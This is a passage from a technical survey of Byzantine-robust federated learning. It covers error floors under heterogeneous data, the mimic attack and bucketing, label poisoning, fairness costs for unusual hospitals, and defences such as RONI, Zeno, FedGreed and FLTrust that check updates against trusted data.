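If the spread is 6, the limit becomes 12.6, which is greater than the length of the average gradient. The proof then no longer rules out a step uphill. Such a step may never happen, since the limit describes the worst case and may be loose.

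As the model approaches the honest optimum, the average gradient shrinks towards zero, but the spread among gradients may not. The effect on the finished model therefore depends on where that spread comes from.

### When all contributors draw from the same population

Suppose n contributors hold m examples each, all drawn from one population, and a share α = f/n of them is Byzantine. (This α is unrelated to the angle above.) Yin and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for bowl-shaped losses, training with the trimmed mean ends within a distance of the best parameters that is proportional to

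α/√m + 1/√(nm),

leaving aside logarithms and the number of parameters. The effect of the starting point shrinks by a constant factor in each round and soon becomes negligible.

The error bound has two terms. The first is the error that attackers can add, which is a fraction α of the typical error of a model trained on one contributor's data. It is proportional to α/√m, where α is the fraction of contributors who are hostile and m is the number of examples each contributor has. The second is the ordinary sampling error for all nm examples from the n contributors, which is proportional to 1/√(nm). With n = 20, α = 0.2 and m = 10,000, the terms are 0.0020 and 0.0022, ignoring constant factors. Quadrupling each contributor's data halves both terms, but quadrupling the number of contributors halves only the second if a fifth of them are still hostile.

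Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on α, n and m. An earlier method by Chen and colleagues, which takes the geometric median of group averages, has an error bound with √α in place of the trimmed mean's α. When 1% of contributors are hostile, this makes the term due to attackers ten times larger.

The coordinate-wise median has an additional term of 1/m. For hospitals with 10,000 records each, this term is a negligible 0.0001. For phones with ten examples each, it is 0.1, which is more than the other two terms combined if 10,000 phones take part and a fifth are hostile. In return, the median's proof needs weaker assumptions. It requires only a limit on how lopsided the distribution of honest gradients is, whereas the trimmed mean's proof requires very large honest gradients to be exponentially rare.

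These rates can get worse as the number of parameters, d, grows. Under the weaker assumption that honest gradients have bounded covariance, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean can have errors √d times larger than the best attainable, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000, which is why some researchers turned to high-dimensional filters.

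Yin and colleagues' 2018 tests on handwritten digits suggest that the protection works for small models. Two of 40 machines relabelled their digits, for example turning 0 into 9 and 1 into 8. With plain averaging, this cut a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%.

### When their data differ

Every term in the formula above shrinks as the contributors gather more data, unless the honest contributors' data come from different populations.

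Suppose a model has a single parameter x, and each hospital's loss is ½(x − a)², where a is the value that suits its own patients. Twelve honest general hospitals have a = 0 and four honest children's hospitals have a = 1, so the best value for the sixteen honest hospitals is 0.25. Four attackers pretend to be general hospitals. In every round the server receives sixteen gradients equal to x and four equal to x − 1. Because sixteen contributors agree, any rule that tolerates four attackers must return x. As a result, x moves to 0 and stays there, however many rounds the server runs and however many patients each hospital adds.

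Researchers call the error that remains an error floor. Let Q be the average loss of the honest contributors and let G² be a limit, valid for all parameters, on the variance of their exact gradients. G therefore measures heterogeneity. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proved that after T rounds of gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule, the server can output parameters x̂ for which

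‖∇Q(x̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (Q(x₀) − Q_min)/T.

Here x₀ is the starting point, Q_min is the lowest value of Q, and L limits how quickly the gradient of Q can change. The last term halves whenever the number of rounds doubles, but 4κG² does not change. In the hospital example, G² is 0.1875 and the squared gradient at x = 0 is 0.0625, which equals κG² for a rule with the best possible coefficient.

Many ordinary problems have no finite G. Suppose one contributor's gradient is x and another's is always 0, which can happen when fitting a straight line by least squares. The variance of the two gradients is x²/4, and it grows without limit as x does. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore allowed the variance to grow with the average gradient:

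variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇Q‖².

Roughly, G measures how far apart the contributors' optima are, and B measures how much their gradients differ in scale. In the two-contributor example, G = 0 and B = 1 are enough.

With this definition the attackers no longer need half of the places. Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can offer any guarantee unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

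If B = 1, the attackers' share has to stay below a third, so 20 contributors can include at most six attackers instead of nine. Below that threshold, the excess loss Q(x̂) − Q_min that an algorithm can guarantee is never smaller than

(1/8μ) · G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. For n = 20 and f = 4, the last fraction is 0.33 when B² = 0, 0.5 when B² = 1 and 10 when B² = 2.9. At B² = 3 the guarantee disappears.

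The proof is a more elaborate version of the example with sixteen 0s and four 1s. One group of f contributors strongly favours some value z, another group of f strongly favours 0, and the remaining n − 2f mildly favour 0. Either group of f might be the attackers, so whatever model the server outputs will be wrong in at least one of the two cases. If B is large enough, the middle group's preferences can be so mild that z can be arbitrarily far from 0.

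Allouah and colleagues also proved an upper limit. For losses on which a small gradient implies a nearly minimal loss, robust gradient descent ends with an excess loss of at most

κG² / (2μ(1 − κB²)),

provided that κB² < 1. With κ = f/(n − 2f), this matches the lower limit apart from a constant factor. But known rules have larger coefficients. For 20 contributors and f = 4, the best conceivable rule would allow any B² below 3. The Huber-type rule's upper limit of 1.00 allows B² below 1, and MultiKrum's 4.43 only B² below 0.23. Much of what is possible in principle thus remains unproved for rules that a server can run today. The factor 1 − κB² also appears in the speed of convergence, so training takes about twice as long when κB² = 0.5. Nobody knows whether a better method could avoid this delay.

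### Adding sampling noise

The results on differing data assume that contributors compute exact gradients. In April 2026, Ruan and colleagues extended them to stochastic gradients with a noise variance of at most σ². The average squared gradient over T rounds has an error floor proportional to

(κσ² + κG²) / (1 − κB²),

plus a part that shrinks with 1/√T. If each honest contributor sends its momentum, σ² moves into the shrinking part and the floor falls to κG²/(1 − κB²). Momentum therefore removes the damage due to noise but not the damage due to heterogeneity, since averaging a children's hospital's gradients over time still gives a children's hospital's gradient. Tests on small image classifiers agreed with this. When 17 honest workers had similar data and used one image at a time, momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging, and with very different data a gap remained.

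Ruan and colleagues describe their bounds as tight. For the lower bound, they constructed an artificial rule that makes the largest error its κ permits in every round. So nobody can prove a smaller floor from κ alone, but a real rule with the same κ may do better.

The same pattern appears in other recent work. Gaucher and colleagues showed that training with a robust rule is a case of gradient descent with an imprecise gradient, whose squared error is at most κG² + κB²‖∇Q‖². Existing theory about imprecise gradients then yields the same floor. They also used this approach to design accelerated methods that need fewer rounds but tolerate fewer attackers. If the loss is 100 times more sharply curved in some directions than in others, the tolerated share of attackers falls from around 1/100 to around 1/1,000 in the worst case, ignoring constants. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*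 (2026) drops the fixed limit L and still finds a floor proportional to heterogeneity. In *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026), the error limit shrinks each round towards a residual level that depends on sampling variability and contamination, so a model whose error starts below that level is not guaranteed to improve.

### The premises

The guarantees hold only under certain conditions:

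- At most f contributors are Byzantine, and f < n/2. With heterogeneous data the share must also be below 1/(2 + B²). Proofs that rely on momentum need the same contributors to be Byzantine throughout, whereas Chen and colleagues allow a different set in each round because their contributors compute gradients on all their local data.
- Honest stochastic gradients are right on average, independent of one another, and have a noise variance of at most σ².
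- The honest contributors' gradients differ by no more than G and B allow, and κB² < 1. The proofs from 2017 and 2018 assume that everyone draws from the same population, so that G = B = 0 apart from sampling error.
- The server is honest. It sends everyone the same parameters, applies the agreed rule and takes the resulting step.
- The gradient of the loss changes at a limited rate. Limits on the excess loss also need a positive μ, which neural networks generally lack. For them the proofs promise only a small gradient, and a mediocre model can have one too.

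G, B and σ describe data that the server never receives, which leaves the curator to judge whether the premises are plausible.

### What the guarantees leave out

None of these results helps find the attackers. The definition of κ* covers every possible honest group at once, so a rule can satisfy it without indicating which group is actually honest. In its worst case, MultiKrum keeps all four attackers and discards four honest contributors, and its error is still within the proven limit.

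The guarantees also do not rule out backdoors. Q measures the loss on honest contributors' data, where the trigger normally does not appear. A large neural network can reach nearly the same Q with many different parameter settings, some of which may include a backdoor.

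## What goes wrong when honest contributors hold different data?

Suppose 21 honest contributors each send one number. Eleven send +1 and ten send −1, so the average is 1/21, or about 0.05. The median and the geometric median are both +1. Krum also picks +1, because each +1 has ten identical neighbours and each −1 has only nine. Under any of these three rules, the model takes the same step as if all 21 had sent +1.

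*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) applies this example to contributors who hold different data. Noisy gradients cause a similar failure, which larger batches fix. Larger batches don't help here because they only give each contributor a more exact estimate of its own +1 or −1.

### Rare digits disappear

Karimireddy and colleagues then trained a small neural network on handwritten digits, again without attackers. They made each digit about half as common as the one before it, so the most common appeared some 500 times as often as the rarest. They sorted the images by digit and divided them equally among the contributors, in order. They report 20 contributors in the main text and 24 in an appendix. With 24, about twelve contributors would hold only the most common digit, six only the second most common, and three only the third,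 while the last three would share the other seven digits.

Plain averaging scored 98.75% and centred clipping 98.78%, while Krum scored 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. When all digits were equally common and each contributor held a random sample, every rule scored at least 97.7%. The two setups differ in both the mix of digits and how the digits were divided among contributors, so sorting alone may not explain the whole gap.

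The test images had the same imbalance, so a model could score 80% without recognizing most of the digits. The two most common digits made up about 75% of the images and the three most common about 87%, so Karimireddy and colleagues concluded that models trained with the weaker rules recognized only two or three digits. If every digit had counted equally, a model that recognized three of them would have scored about 30%.

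The reason is easiest to see for the coordinate-wise median. If a contributor's data contains no sevens, "seven" is always the wrong answer there, so the contributor's gradient makes the model less likely to give that answer. If seven is a rare digit, nearly everyone sends such a gradient, and the median also makes the model less likely to answer "seven".

### Copying an honest contributor

Attackers can create this kind of imbalance even when the data have none. Karimireddy and colleagues designed the mimic attack, in which all the Byzantine contributors send copies of one honest contributor's vector, so a filter cannot tell the copies from the original. To choose a target, the attackers watch the honest vectors for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which those vectors vary most, and copy a contributor whose vector lies far out in that direction.

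Suppose 20 honest contributors send values, ten of them +1 and ten −1, and five attackers copy one of the +1s. The average of the honest values is 0. The plain average of all 25 values is 0.2, but the median and Krum both return +1.

The researchers tested the attack with 20 honest contributors and five copiers. All digits were equally common this time, and the honest contributors again held sorted data. Averaging reached 92.73% accuracy, the coordinate-wise median 64.27% and Krum 37.33%. Even averaging stayed below 93%, probably because these runs lasted 600 steps instead of 4,500. Krum does worst because the five copies lie at distance zero from their target, which lowers the target's score. If Krum then selects that vector repeatedly, the model learns mainly from one contributor's digit.

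The same attack left every rule above 90% accuracy when the data was randomly shuffled, because copying one honest contributor is nearly harmless when they all send similar updates.

### Mixing contributions first

The repair that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed is called bucketing. In every round, the server takes three steps:

1. Shuffle the contributions at random.
2. Divide them into buckets of s contributions and average each bucket.
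3. Apply the robust rule to the bucket averages.

In the example with five copiers, splitting the 25 values into buckets of two gives twelve pair averages and one leftover value. About half of the pairs contain a +1 and a −1, which average to 0. The median of the thirteen results equals the honest average, 0, in 98% of possible shuffles.

Averaging contributions in buckets of s reduces the variance among honest buckets by a factor of s, but a single attacker can corrupt a whole bucket. Buckets of two can therefore nearly double the Byzantine share, from 5 in 25 to 5 in 13. Buckets of three would leave nine averages, and five attackers could corrupt a majority of them. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with a suitable bucket size, the geometric median tolerates any Byzantine share below a half and Krum any share below a quarter, both with errors of the best possible order.

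Small groups have too few members for bucketing. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, points out that real medical collaborations often connect only three to six hospitals. With four hospitals, buckets of two leave only two averages, and a single attacker controls one of them.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for both of the experiments with sorted data.

| Rule | No attack, rare digits | With buckets of two | Copying attack | With buckets of two |
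|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Bucketing improved all three weak rules, but none did as well as plain averaging. It is also hard to tell how many of the rare digits bucketing helped models recognise, because the five most common digits made up 97% of the test images in the first experiment. A model could therefore score 97% without recognising any of the other five.

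Bucketing also depends on chance. In 2% of the shuffles in the example, enough +1s land together that the median is still +1, so the proof bounds the error only on average over shuffles. Allouah and colleagues designed nearest-neighbour mixing to remove this dependence on chance.

With n = 25 and f = 5, mixing replaces each value with the average of the 20 values nearest to it, including itself. For a +1, these are all fifteen +1s and five −1s, which average 0.5. For a −1, they are all ten −1s and ten +1s, which average 0. Fifteen of the 25 mixed values are 0.5, so the median is always 0.5. This halves the median's error, but the plain average, 0.2, is still closer to the honest average. Mixing works better with fewer attackers. With a single copier, n is 21 and f is 1, and mixing lowers the median from 1 to 0.1.

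In tests on digits and small colour photographs published in 2023, mixing did considerably better than earlier methods, including bucketing.

### Keeping everyone, within limits

Centred clipping did well in both experiments without any mixing. It shortens contributions that are far from its starting point but never drops one, so both the +1s and the −1s affect the result. If it starts from 0 with a radius of 1, it clips nothing in the example and returns 0.2, the same as the plain average.

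Its weakness is still the choice of radius. Karimireddy and colleagues set the radius with a simple formula that usually worked but failed under label swapping when contributors used very long momentum. They left open the problem of designing a rule that adjusts its own radius.

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proves that centred clipping is equivalent to a Huber-type rule and shows that outliers can bias both, to the point of failure when the data differ greatly and the outliers are numerous. A clipped vector still influences the result, however remote it is, and the influence of many such vectors in the same direction adds up. The paper proposes a loss that stops growing beyond a cut-off, so that vectors past that point have no influence. However, this also removes the influence of honest contributors whose vectors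 are equally remote.

Other recent methods change how the server judges or weights contributions. *ProDiGy* (2025) uses dissimilarity as well as proximity, which seems sensible given the mimic attack, since a rule based only on closeness rewards copying. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) learn each contributor's weight, alternating between updating the weights and updating the model. Both papers report their clearest gains where older rules struggle, such as when contributors hold very different data.

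### When plain averaging is the better choice

Averaging, which robust rules are meant to replace, came first or nearly first in every experiment above. But the attacks in those experiments were unusually limited, because the attackers sent only vectors that an honest contributor had also sent. This limit can arise naturally when attackers can change only their labels.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They give the example of a secure email system in which hostile users can mark spam as legitimate but cannot change the software that trains the filter.

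Let δ be the share of poisoned contributors, g the average honest gradient and p the average poisoned one. The plain average of everyone's gradients is

(1 − δ)·g + δ·p,

so its error is δ·‖p − g‖. An attacker who can send anything can make this as large as it likes. But in a simple classifier, an image's gradient consists of its pixel values multiplied by the errors in the model's predicted probabilities. Those errors lie between −1 and 1 whatever the label is. A false label can change the direction of the gradient, but it can't make it a thousand times longer.

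Peng and colleagues compare two distances. A is the furthest that a poisoned contributor's gradient can be from g, and ξ is the furthest that an honest contributor's can be. After long training, the squared gradient that remains is at most proportional to δ²A² for averaging and to ρ²ξ² for a robust rule, where ρ is the rule's worst error as a multiple of ξ. They also proved that any method which treats contributors alike can leave a squared gradient proportional to

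δ² · min(A², ξ²).

If A is no larger than ξ, no method can beat averaging by more than a constant factor, and the robust rules have weaker guarantees. When A and ξ are about equal and 20% of contributors are poisoned, the limit for the trimmed mean is 2.8 times that for averaging, and the limit for centred clipping is five times, ignoring constants. At 40%, the limit for the trimmed mean is 25 times that for averaging.

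The result depends on how much the honest contributors' data differ. If they all draw from one population, ξ is close to 0 and a good robust rule leaves almost no error, while averaging is still affected by A. If each honest contributor holds a single class of images, ξ grows to about the size of A.

Tests with small image classifiers supported this. One of ten contributors swapped its labels, for instance relabelling 0 as 9. When each contributor held a single class, averaging beat all the robust rules on both digits and colour photographs. When every contributor held a random sample of the digits, averaging did clearly worse than the robust rules in the simplest model. Between these two extremes, the best method varied. The single-class test is unusual, though, because only the poisoned contributor held its class. A rule that perfectly excluded that contributor would have left the model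 with no examples of the class, which helps explain why every method did worse than training without an attack.

Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when honest contributors' data differ enough, or when label poisoning disturbs the gradients about as much as those honest differences do. Averaging seems reasonable for the email filter, but it is risky for hospitals that train on their own machines, because a hospital that can alter its labels can usually also alter its update. The proofs also concern the overall loss, so they provide little assurance against an attacker who wants to change the result for one patient.

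### Whose data the rule discards

An outlying vector may come from an attacker or from an honest contributor with unusual patients. Karimireddy and colleagues stress that the server cannot distinguish the two cases, which causes the error floor.

The two mixing repairs help when honest contributors split nearly evenly, but a minority no larger than f still has no influence. In the earlier example, sixteen of the twenty honest contributors send 0 and four send 1, with f = 4. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces every 0 with the average of sixteen 0s, so the median is still 0. With buckets of two, the four 1s can reach at most four of the ten buckets, so the median is again 0. Centred clipping would give the minority some influence. Starting from 0 with a radius of 0.5, it returns 0.1, half of the true average of 0.2. But four attackers who sent 1 would move the model just as far.

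Malkani measured who loses influence, using real medical data that had not been split up artificially for an experiment. The November 2026 study covers heart disease at four hospitals, breast-cancer survival in six regions and skin lesions at six centres. In the runs below, the server guarded against one attacker, but nobody attacked. Relative influence is a hospital's share in the result divided by an equal share, so 0.5 means half of what averaging would give it. Scores are out of 100.

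| Data | Averaging: overall / worst-served | Median: overall / worst-served | Least influence under the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 70.9 / 66.6 | 72.8 / 69.8 | Switzerland, the smallest (0.49) |
| Breast cancer | 82.0 / 64.3 | 79.2 / 65.6 | US South, the third largest (0.64) |
| Skin lesions | 49.6 / 43.8 | 44.3 / 37.1 | Centre 0, the largest (0.48) |

The median reduced the influence of both large and small hospitals whose updates were far from the rest. Switzerland, with only 30 patients in the training data, lost half of its influence. For skin lesions, the centre that lost influence had 53% of all the images, while the smallest centre gained influence.

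With the discount, overall accuracy and accuracy at the worst-served hospital both rose in the heart-disease data, but on skin lesions they fell by about five and seven points respectively. Centred clipping barely reduced accuracy on any of the three data sets, which is further evidence for rules that keep every contributor.

Weighting hospitals by their number of records can be worse for small hospitals, even though it seems fairer to patients. In the skin-lesion data, Centre 0 holds more than half of the weight, so the weighted median is always whatever Centre 0 sends. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1% with this median, against 74.3% with weighted averaging. In the heart-disease data, Switzerland's influence fell to zero, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell from 63.0% to 58.8%.

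An attack can also harm one hospital while barely changing the overall figure. When one heart hospital attacked by sending values just inside the normal spread, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under median aggregation and almost nothing under averaging.

Malkani used only linear models, and some of the regional test sets contain very few deaths, so the exact figures may not carry over to large networks. Hospitals are also a rough stand-in for groups of people. For evidence on such groups, Malkani cites Touat and Bouchenak, who observed demographic unfairness under robust aggregation on tabular data. There is still less evidence on minority groups than on rare classes, but the mechanism is the same whenever a few unusual contributors hold most of a group's records.

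One way to tell an unusual hospital from a hostile one is to use information from outside the contributions. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) handle contributors whose data differ greatly by turning each update towards a reference direction, which the server computes from its own small, vetted data set.

### One model or several

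All of this assumes that the contributors' data pull the model in different directions. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this may not hold for large neural networks. If a network is big enough to fit every honest contributor's data, all the honest gradients shrink to zero at the same parameters, so an attacker stands out increasingly as training proceeds. Under this assumption, they proved that robust training can reach the optimum if the attackers' share is small and the gradients do not differ too much along the way. In their tests, the measured difference between gradients fell as they widened the network. The assumption fails, however, if two hospitals give different diagnoses for identical images, because no network can fit both.

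Collecting more data solves part of the problem. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes why honest gradients differ when contributors fit regression models. Some of the difference comes from noisy labels and some from the accidents of a finite sample, and both parts shrink as each contributor uses more examples per round. The finite-sample part plays the role of B² in the guarantees, so larger samples can satisfy the condition κB² < 1 even for a rule with a large κ. The difference between the contributors' true models remains. If a symptom predicts illness in adults but not in children, more records from an adult hospital and a children's hospital will not remove that difference. The analysis also assumes that the contributors' inputs have the same basic statistics, which may not be true of two such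 hospitals.

The remaining conflict comes from requiring one model to suit every contributor. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, therefore lets each contributor keep its own version of part of the model. A shared section turns an input into a list of useful features, and a small final layer, called a head, turns the features into an answer. In each round, every contributor fits its own head to its own data and then sends a gradient for the shared section only. The server combines these gradients with a robust rule and momentum.

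Two hospitals can now agree on how to describe an X-ray but disagree about what the description implies. Toso and colleagues proved that this arrangement removes the lasting error caused by differences between contributors. The remaining errors shrink with more rounds or more examples.

The proof assumes that one shared section would suit every honest contributor, given the right head. It also assumes that each contributor fits its head exactly and has enough data to do so. The contributors who most need help are the least likely to have enough data. A hospital with 30 patients has to fit its head to those 30, and its partners' records can improve only the features. The curator also ends up with a separate model for each contributor, and a new hospital with no labelled data has no head to use.

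## Can the curator check contributions against trusted data?

Krum and the median use only the contributions, so they treat a children's hospital the same as an attacker that sends an identical vector. A curator can add outside information by setting aside trusted data that it believes to be correct and representative, such as TorMentor's validation set. If the hospitals have 1,000 X-rays whose diagnoses two radiologists have confirmed, the server can test each update on those X-rays before using it.

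Checking against trusted data compares each update with a fixed standard instead of with the other updates. A poisoned update that makes the model worse on the confirmed X-rays does so whether one contributor out of twenty sends it or fifteen do. These checks can therefore work when most contributors are dishonest, which no rule based on the contributions alone can do.

### Reject on negative influence

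Reject on negative influence (RONI) is older than federated learning. The curator trains one model on trusted data and a second on the trusted data plus some untrusted examples, then compares the two on a validation set. If the second model is significantly worse, the curator rejects the untrusted examples. The method requires all the data to be in one place, which federated learning rules out.

For TorMentor, Fung and colleagues adapted the idea to updates. At random intervals, the broker runs a validation round:

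1. It freezes a copy of the current model and sends it to every contributor.
2. Each contributor returns an update to that copy.
3. The broker measures the copy's error on the curator's validation set with and without each update.
4. It adds any change in error to the contributor's running total, and penalises contributors whose totals exceed a threshold.

The score is the rise in validation error. If an update takes the error from 20.0% to 21.5%, it scores 1.5 points, and one that lowers the error to 19.8% scores −0.2. The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would penalise the helpful update. Validation requests look like ordinary ones, so attackers can't tell when the broker is testing them and behave well only then. Penalised contributors may stay, but they must solve a harder computational puzzle before each update, which slows them down.

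In 2018, Fung and colleagues tested this with eight contributors and a simple model that predicted credit card defaults. The validation set had 9,000 customer records, and the threshold was 2%. When a quarter of the contributors were poisoners, the model still converged, but more slowly. When half were poisoners, the model began to get worse, but within 30 seconds the broker had made the puzzles harder for all of them, and the model recovered. When three quarters were poisoners, the model lost much of its accuracy within 20 seconds and struggled to recover.

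The penalties came too late in that last run because TorMentor applies most updates without testing them, so a large group of attackers can do a lot of damage before the next validation rounds. A server that tested every update first would avoid the delay but need more computation.

A stricter threshold catches attackers sooner but also flags honest contributors. Fung and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.5% with honest contributors who added random noise to their updates to protect their privacy. With moderate noise, the model converged in 480 seconds. With strong noise, the broker flagged every contributor and the model never converged. Privacy noise makes an update less useful, so RONI cannot distinguish a noisy honest update from sabotage.

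### How much trusted data a check needs

A threshold of 0.5% is only sensible if the curator can measure such small differences. When a model's true error rate is p, the error rate measured on n examples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 10% and n = 1,000, this is 0.95 percentage points, so the model could easily score 9% or 11%.

Comparing two models on the same examples is more precise, because the examples that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one of the models is right on a share q of the n examples, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/n). With q = 2% and n = 1,000, it is 0.45 points, compared with 1.34 points if the curator tested each model on a separate set of 1,000.

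One update usually changes few of the model's answers, and an attacker can make the change small on purpose. Suppose an update affects whether the model is right on 0.5% of X-rays and raises the error rate by 0.1 points. The curator would need about 20,000 trusted X-rays for that rise to equal two standard errors, and with that many it might not need the other hospitals. TorMentor's running totals help because repeated small harms add up. But the effects of any peculiarities in the validation set also add up, because the broker uses the same examples each time.

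The loss is often a better measure than the error rate. If an update lowers the model's confidence in a correct diagnosis from 90% to 70%, the loss rises, but the error rate stays the same because the diagnosis is still correct.

### Leaving out one contribution at a time

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) compared two measures, error rate and loss. For each contribution, the server runs its aggregation rule once with the contribution and once without it, then tests both resulting models on validation data. Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) discards the contributions that raise the error rate most, and loss-function-based rejection (LFR) discards those that raise the loss most. Both methods discard as many contributions as the assumed number of attackers, then aggregate the rest.

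The researchers used 100 contributors, 20 of them attackers, and 100 validation images of handwritten digits. The table gives the error rates of a simple classifier in per cent.

| Rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no check | With ERR | With LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12 | 23 | 21 | 12 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Median | Krum | 13 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
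| Krum | Krum | 14 | 72 | 62 | 58 |

LFR completely undid one attack, but both checks made the median worse under the other attack. With only 100 images, the measured error rate changes in steps of one percentage point and has a standard error of more than three points, so ERR was probably discarding many honest contributions more or less at random.

Krum's poor results probably have a different cause. The attack on Krum uses vectors that lie very close together, so if the server leaves one out, Krum can pick another that is almost the same, and the model hardly changes. Each attacker then looks harmless, although the group controls the outcome. TorMentor avoids this problem by testing each update separately.

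### Ranking updates by how much they help

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, also test each update separately, but they rank the updates instead of setting a threshold. The server waits until all updates have arrived and then draws a small batch of test examples, so attackers cannot tailor their updates to the batch. The score of an update u is

f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where x is the current model, γ the step size and f the average loss on the test batch. The first two terms give the fall in loss that the update would produce. The last term counts against long updates, because they can do more damage if the score is wrong. The server discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the others.

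Faulty contributors can be a majority in Zeno, as long as b is at least their number. Suppose 12 of 20 contributors are faulty and b = 12, so the server keeps the eight updates with the best scores. Eight updates are honest, so a faulty update can only take an honest one's place by scoring at least as well. The same argument works with 19 faulty contributors out of 20 if the server keeps only one update.

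In the tests, 20 workers trained a small network on colour photographs, and the server used four test images per round. When 12 of the workers sent reversed gradients, only Zeno kept the model from diverging, while averaging, the median and Krum failed.

One test example per round is not enough in general, although Xie and colleagues conclude from their proof that it would be. Suppose the model is a single number x, the loss on an example z is ½(x − z)², and half of all examples are +10 and half −10. The best model is x = 0. An honest contributor proposes 0, an attacker proposes 10, and the server keeps one of them. If the test example is +10, as it is in half of all rounds, the attacker's proposal has a loss of 0 and the honest one a loss of 50, so Zeno picks the attacker's.

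The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes the selected updates are independent of the test examples used to select them. Larger batches mostly solve the problem. With four examples, the attacker succeeds in only one round in 16, when all four are +10, and with 100 examples the attacker almost never succeeds. Zeno worked with one image per round in a test, but the faulty workers in that test had swapped their labels and were not trying to exploit the small batch.

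*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to choose b. Each contributor sends a complete model, and the server sorts the models by their loss on trusted data. It starts with the best model and averages in the next best while the loss keeps falling. For example, the best model might have a loss of 0.40, the average of the best two 0.36, and the average of the best three 0.34. If adding a fourth raises the loss to 0.60, the server stops at three.

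With ten contributors, eight of whom swapped their labels, FedGreed reached 96.8% accuracy on digits when the contributors' data differed moderately. None of the older rules exceeded 33%, as expected, since they need an honest majority. However, the server had an unusually large amount of trusted data. For the colour photographs, it had 5,000 trusted images, as many as the average contributor had for training.

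FedGreed did much worse when each contributor's data came mostly from a few classes. With only three of the ten contributors sending noisy updates, its accuracy on images of clothing averaged 19.4%, against 79.8% for MultiKrum. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that an honest model trained on a few classes also has a high loss on balanced test data, so a noisy model can look just as good. They tested only two simple attacks, in which the attackers did not cooperate. They also omit the proofs of their guarantees.

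### Comparing directions with the server's own update

Instead of measuring losses, a server can use its trusted data to compute an update of its own and see which contributors agree with it. This is the approach of Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*. In each round the server takes these steps:

1. It trains the current model briefly on the trusted data, which gives the update g₀.
2. It gives each contribution gᵢ a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative.
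3. It rescales every contribution to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled contributions, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0).

| Contributor | Sends | Cosine | Trust score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest B | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Attacker C | (−50, 0) | −1 | 0 | no effect |
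| Attacker D | (30, 40) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The weighted average is (0.68, 0.24). Without the attackers, it would have been (0.71, 0).

Attacker C has no influence, and D gains nothing from sending a long vector. Every contribution that counts points within 90 degrees of the server's update, and so does their average, however many attackers there are. Attackers can therefore push the model sideways, as D does, but not in the direction opposite to the server's update. A small sideways push would do little harm if the server's update pointed exactly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, but an update computed from 100 examples is noisy, and moving sideways to it may increase the loss.

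Cao and colleagues also give a theorem that limits the finished model's error for any number of malicious contributors. It assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that the trusted data and all the contributors' data come from the same population. As printed, the limit can't hold for every step size, because with a step size of zero the model never changes, yet the formula implies that its error shrinks in every round. The argument about angles supports FLTrust better than this theorem does.

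The tests from 2020 are encouraging. In one, the curator had 100 trusted images of digits, and 20% of contributors were malicious. An attack designed against the median and trimmed mean raised the median's error rate from 6% to 43%, but FLTrust's from 5% to 6%. A model trained on the trusted images alone had an error rate of 21%, so the contributions still improved the model. On all six data sets, FLTrust's accuracy stayed close to that of averaging without an attack, even when 40% of contributors used an attack designed against FLTrust.

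The trusted data worked better for checking contributions than for training. When the server included its own update in the average, with the maximum trust score, the same attack raised the error rate on digits to 94%.

*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) combines these approaches, using both trust scores and a trial function to filter updates. Its methods also tolerate a Byzantine majority and extend to common optimisers such as Adam and to rounds in which only some contributors take part. The paper tests them on heart recordings (ECGs) from medical institutions and on synthetic data.

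### Choosing among a few candidate answers

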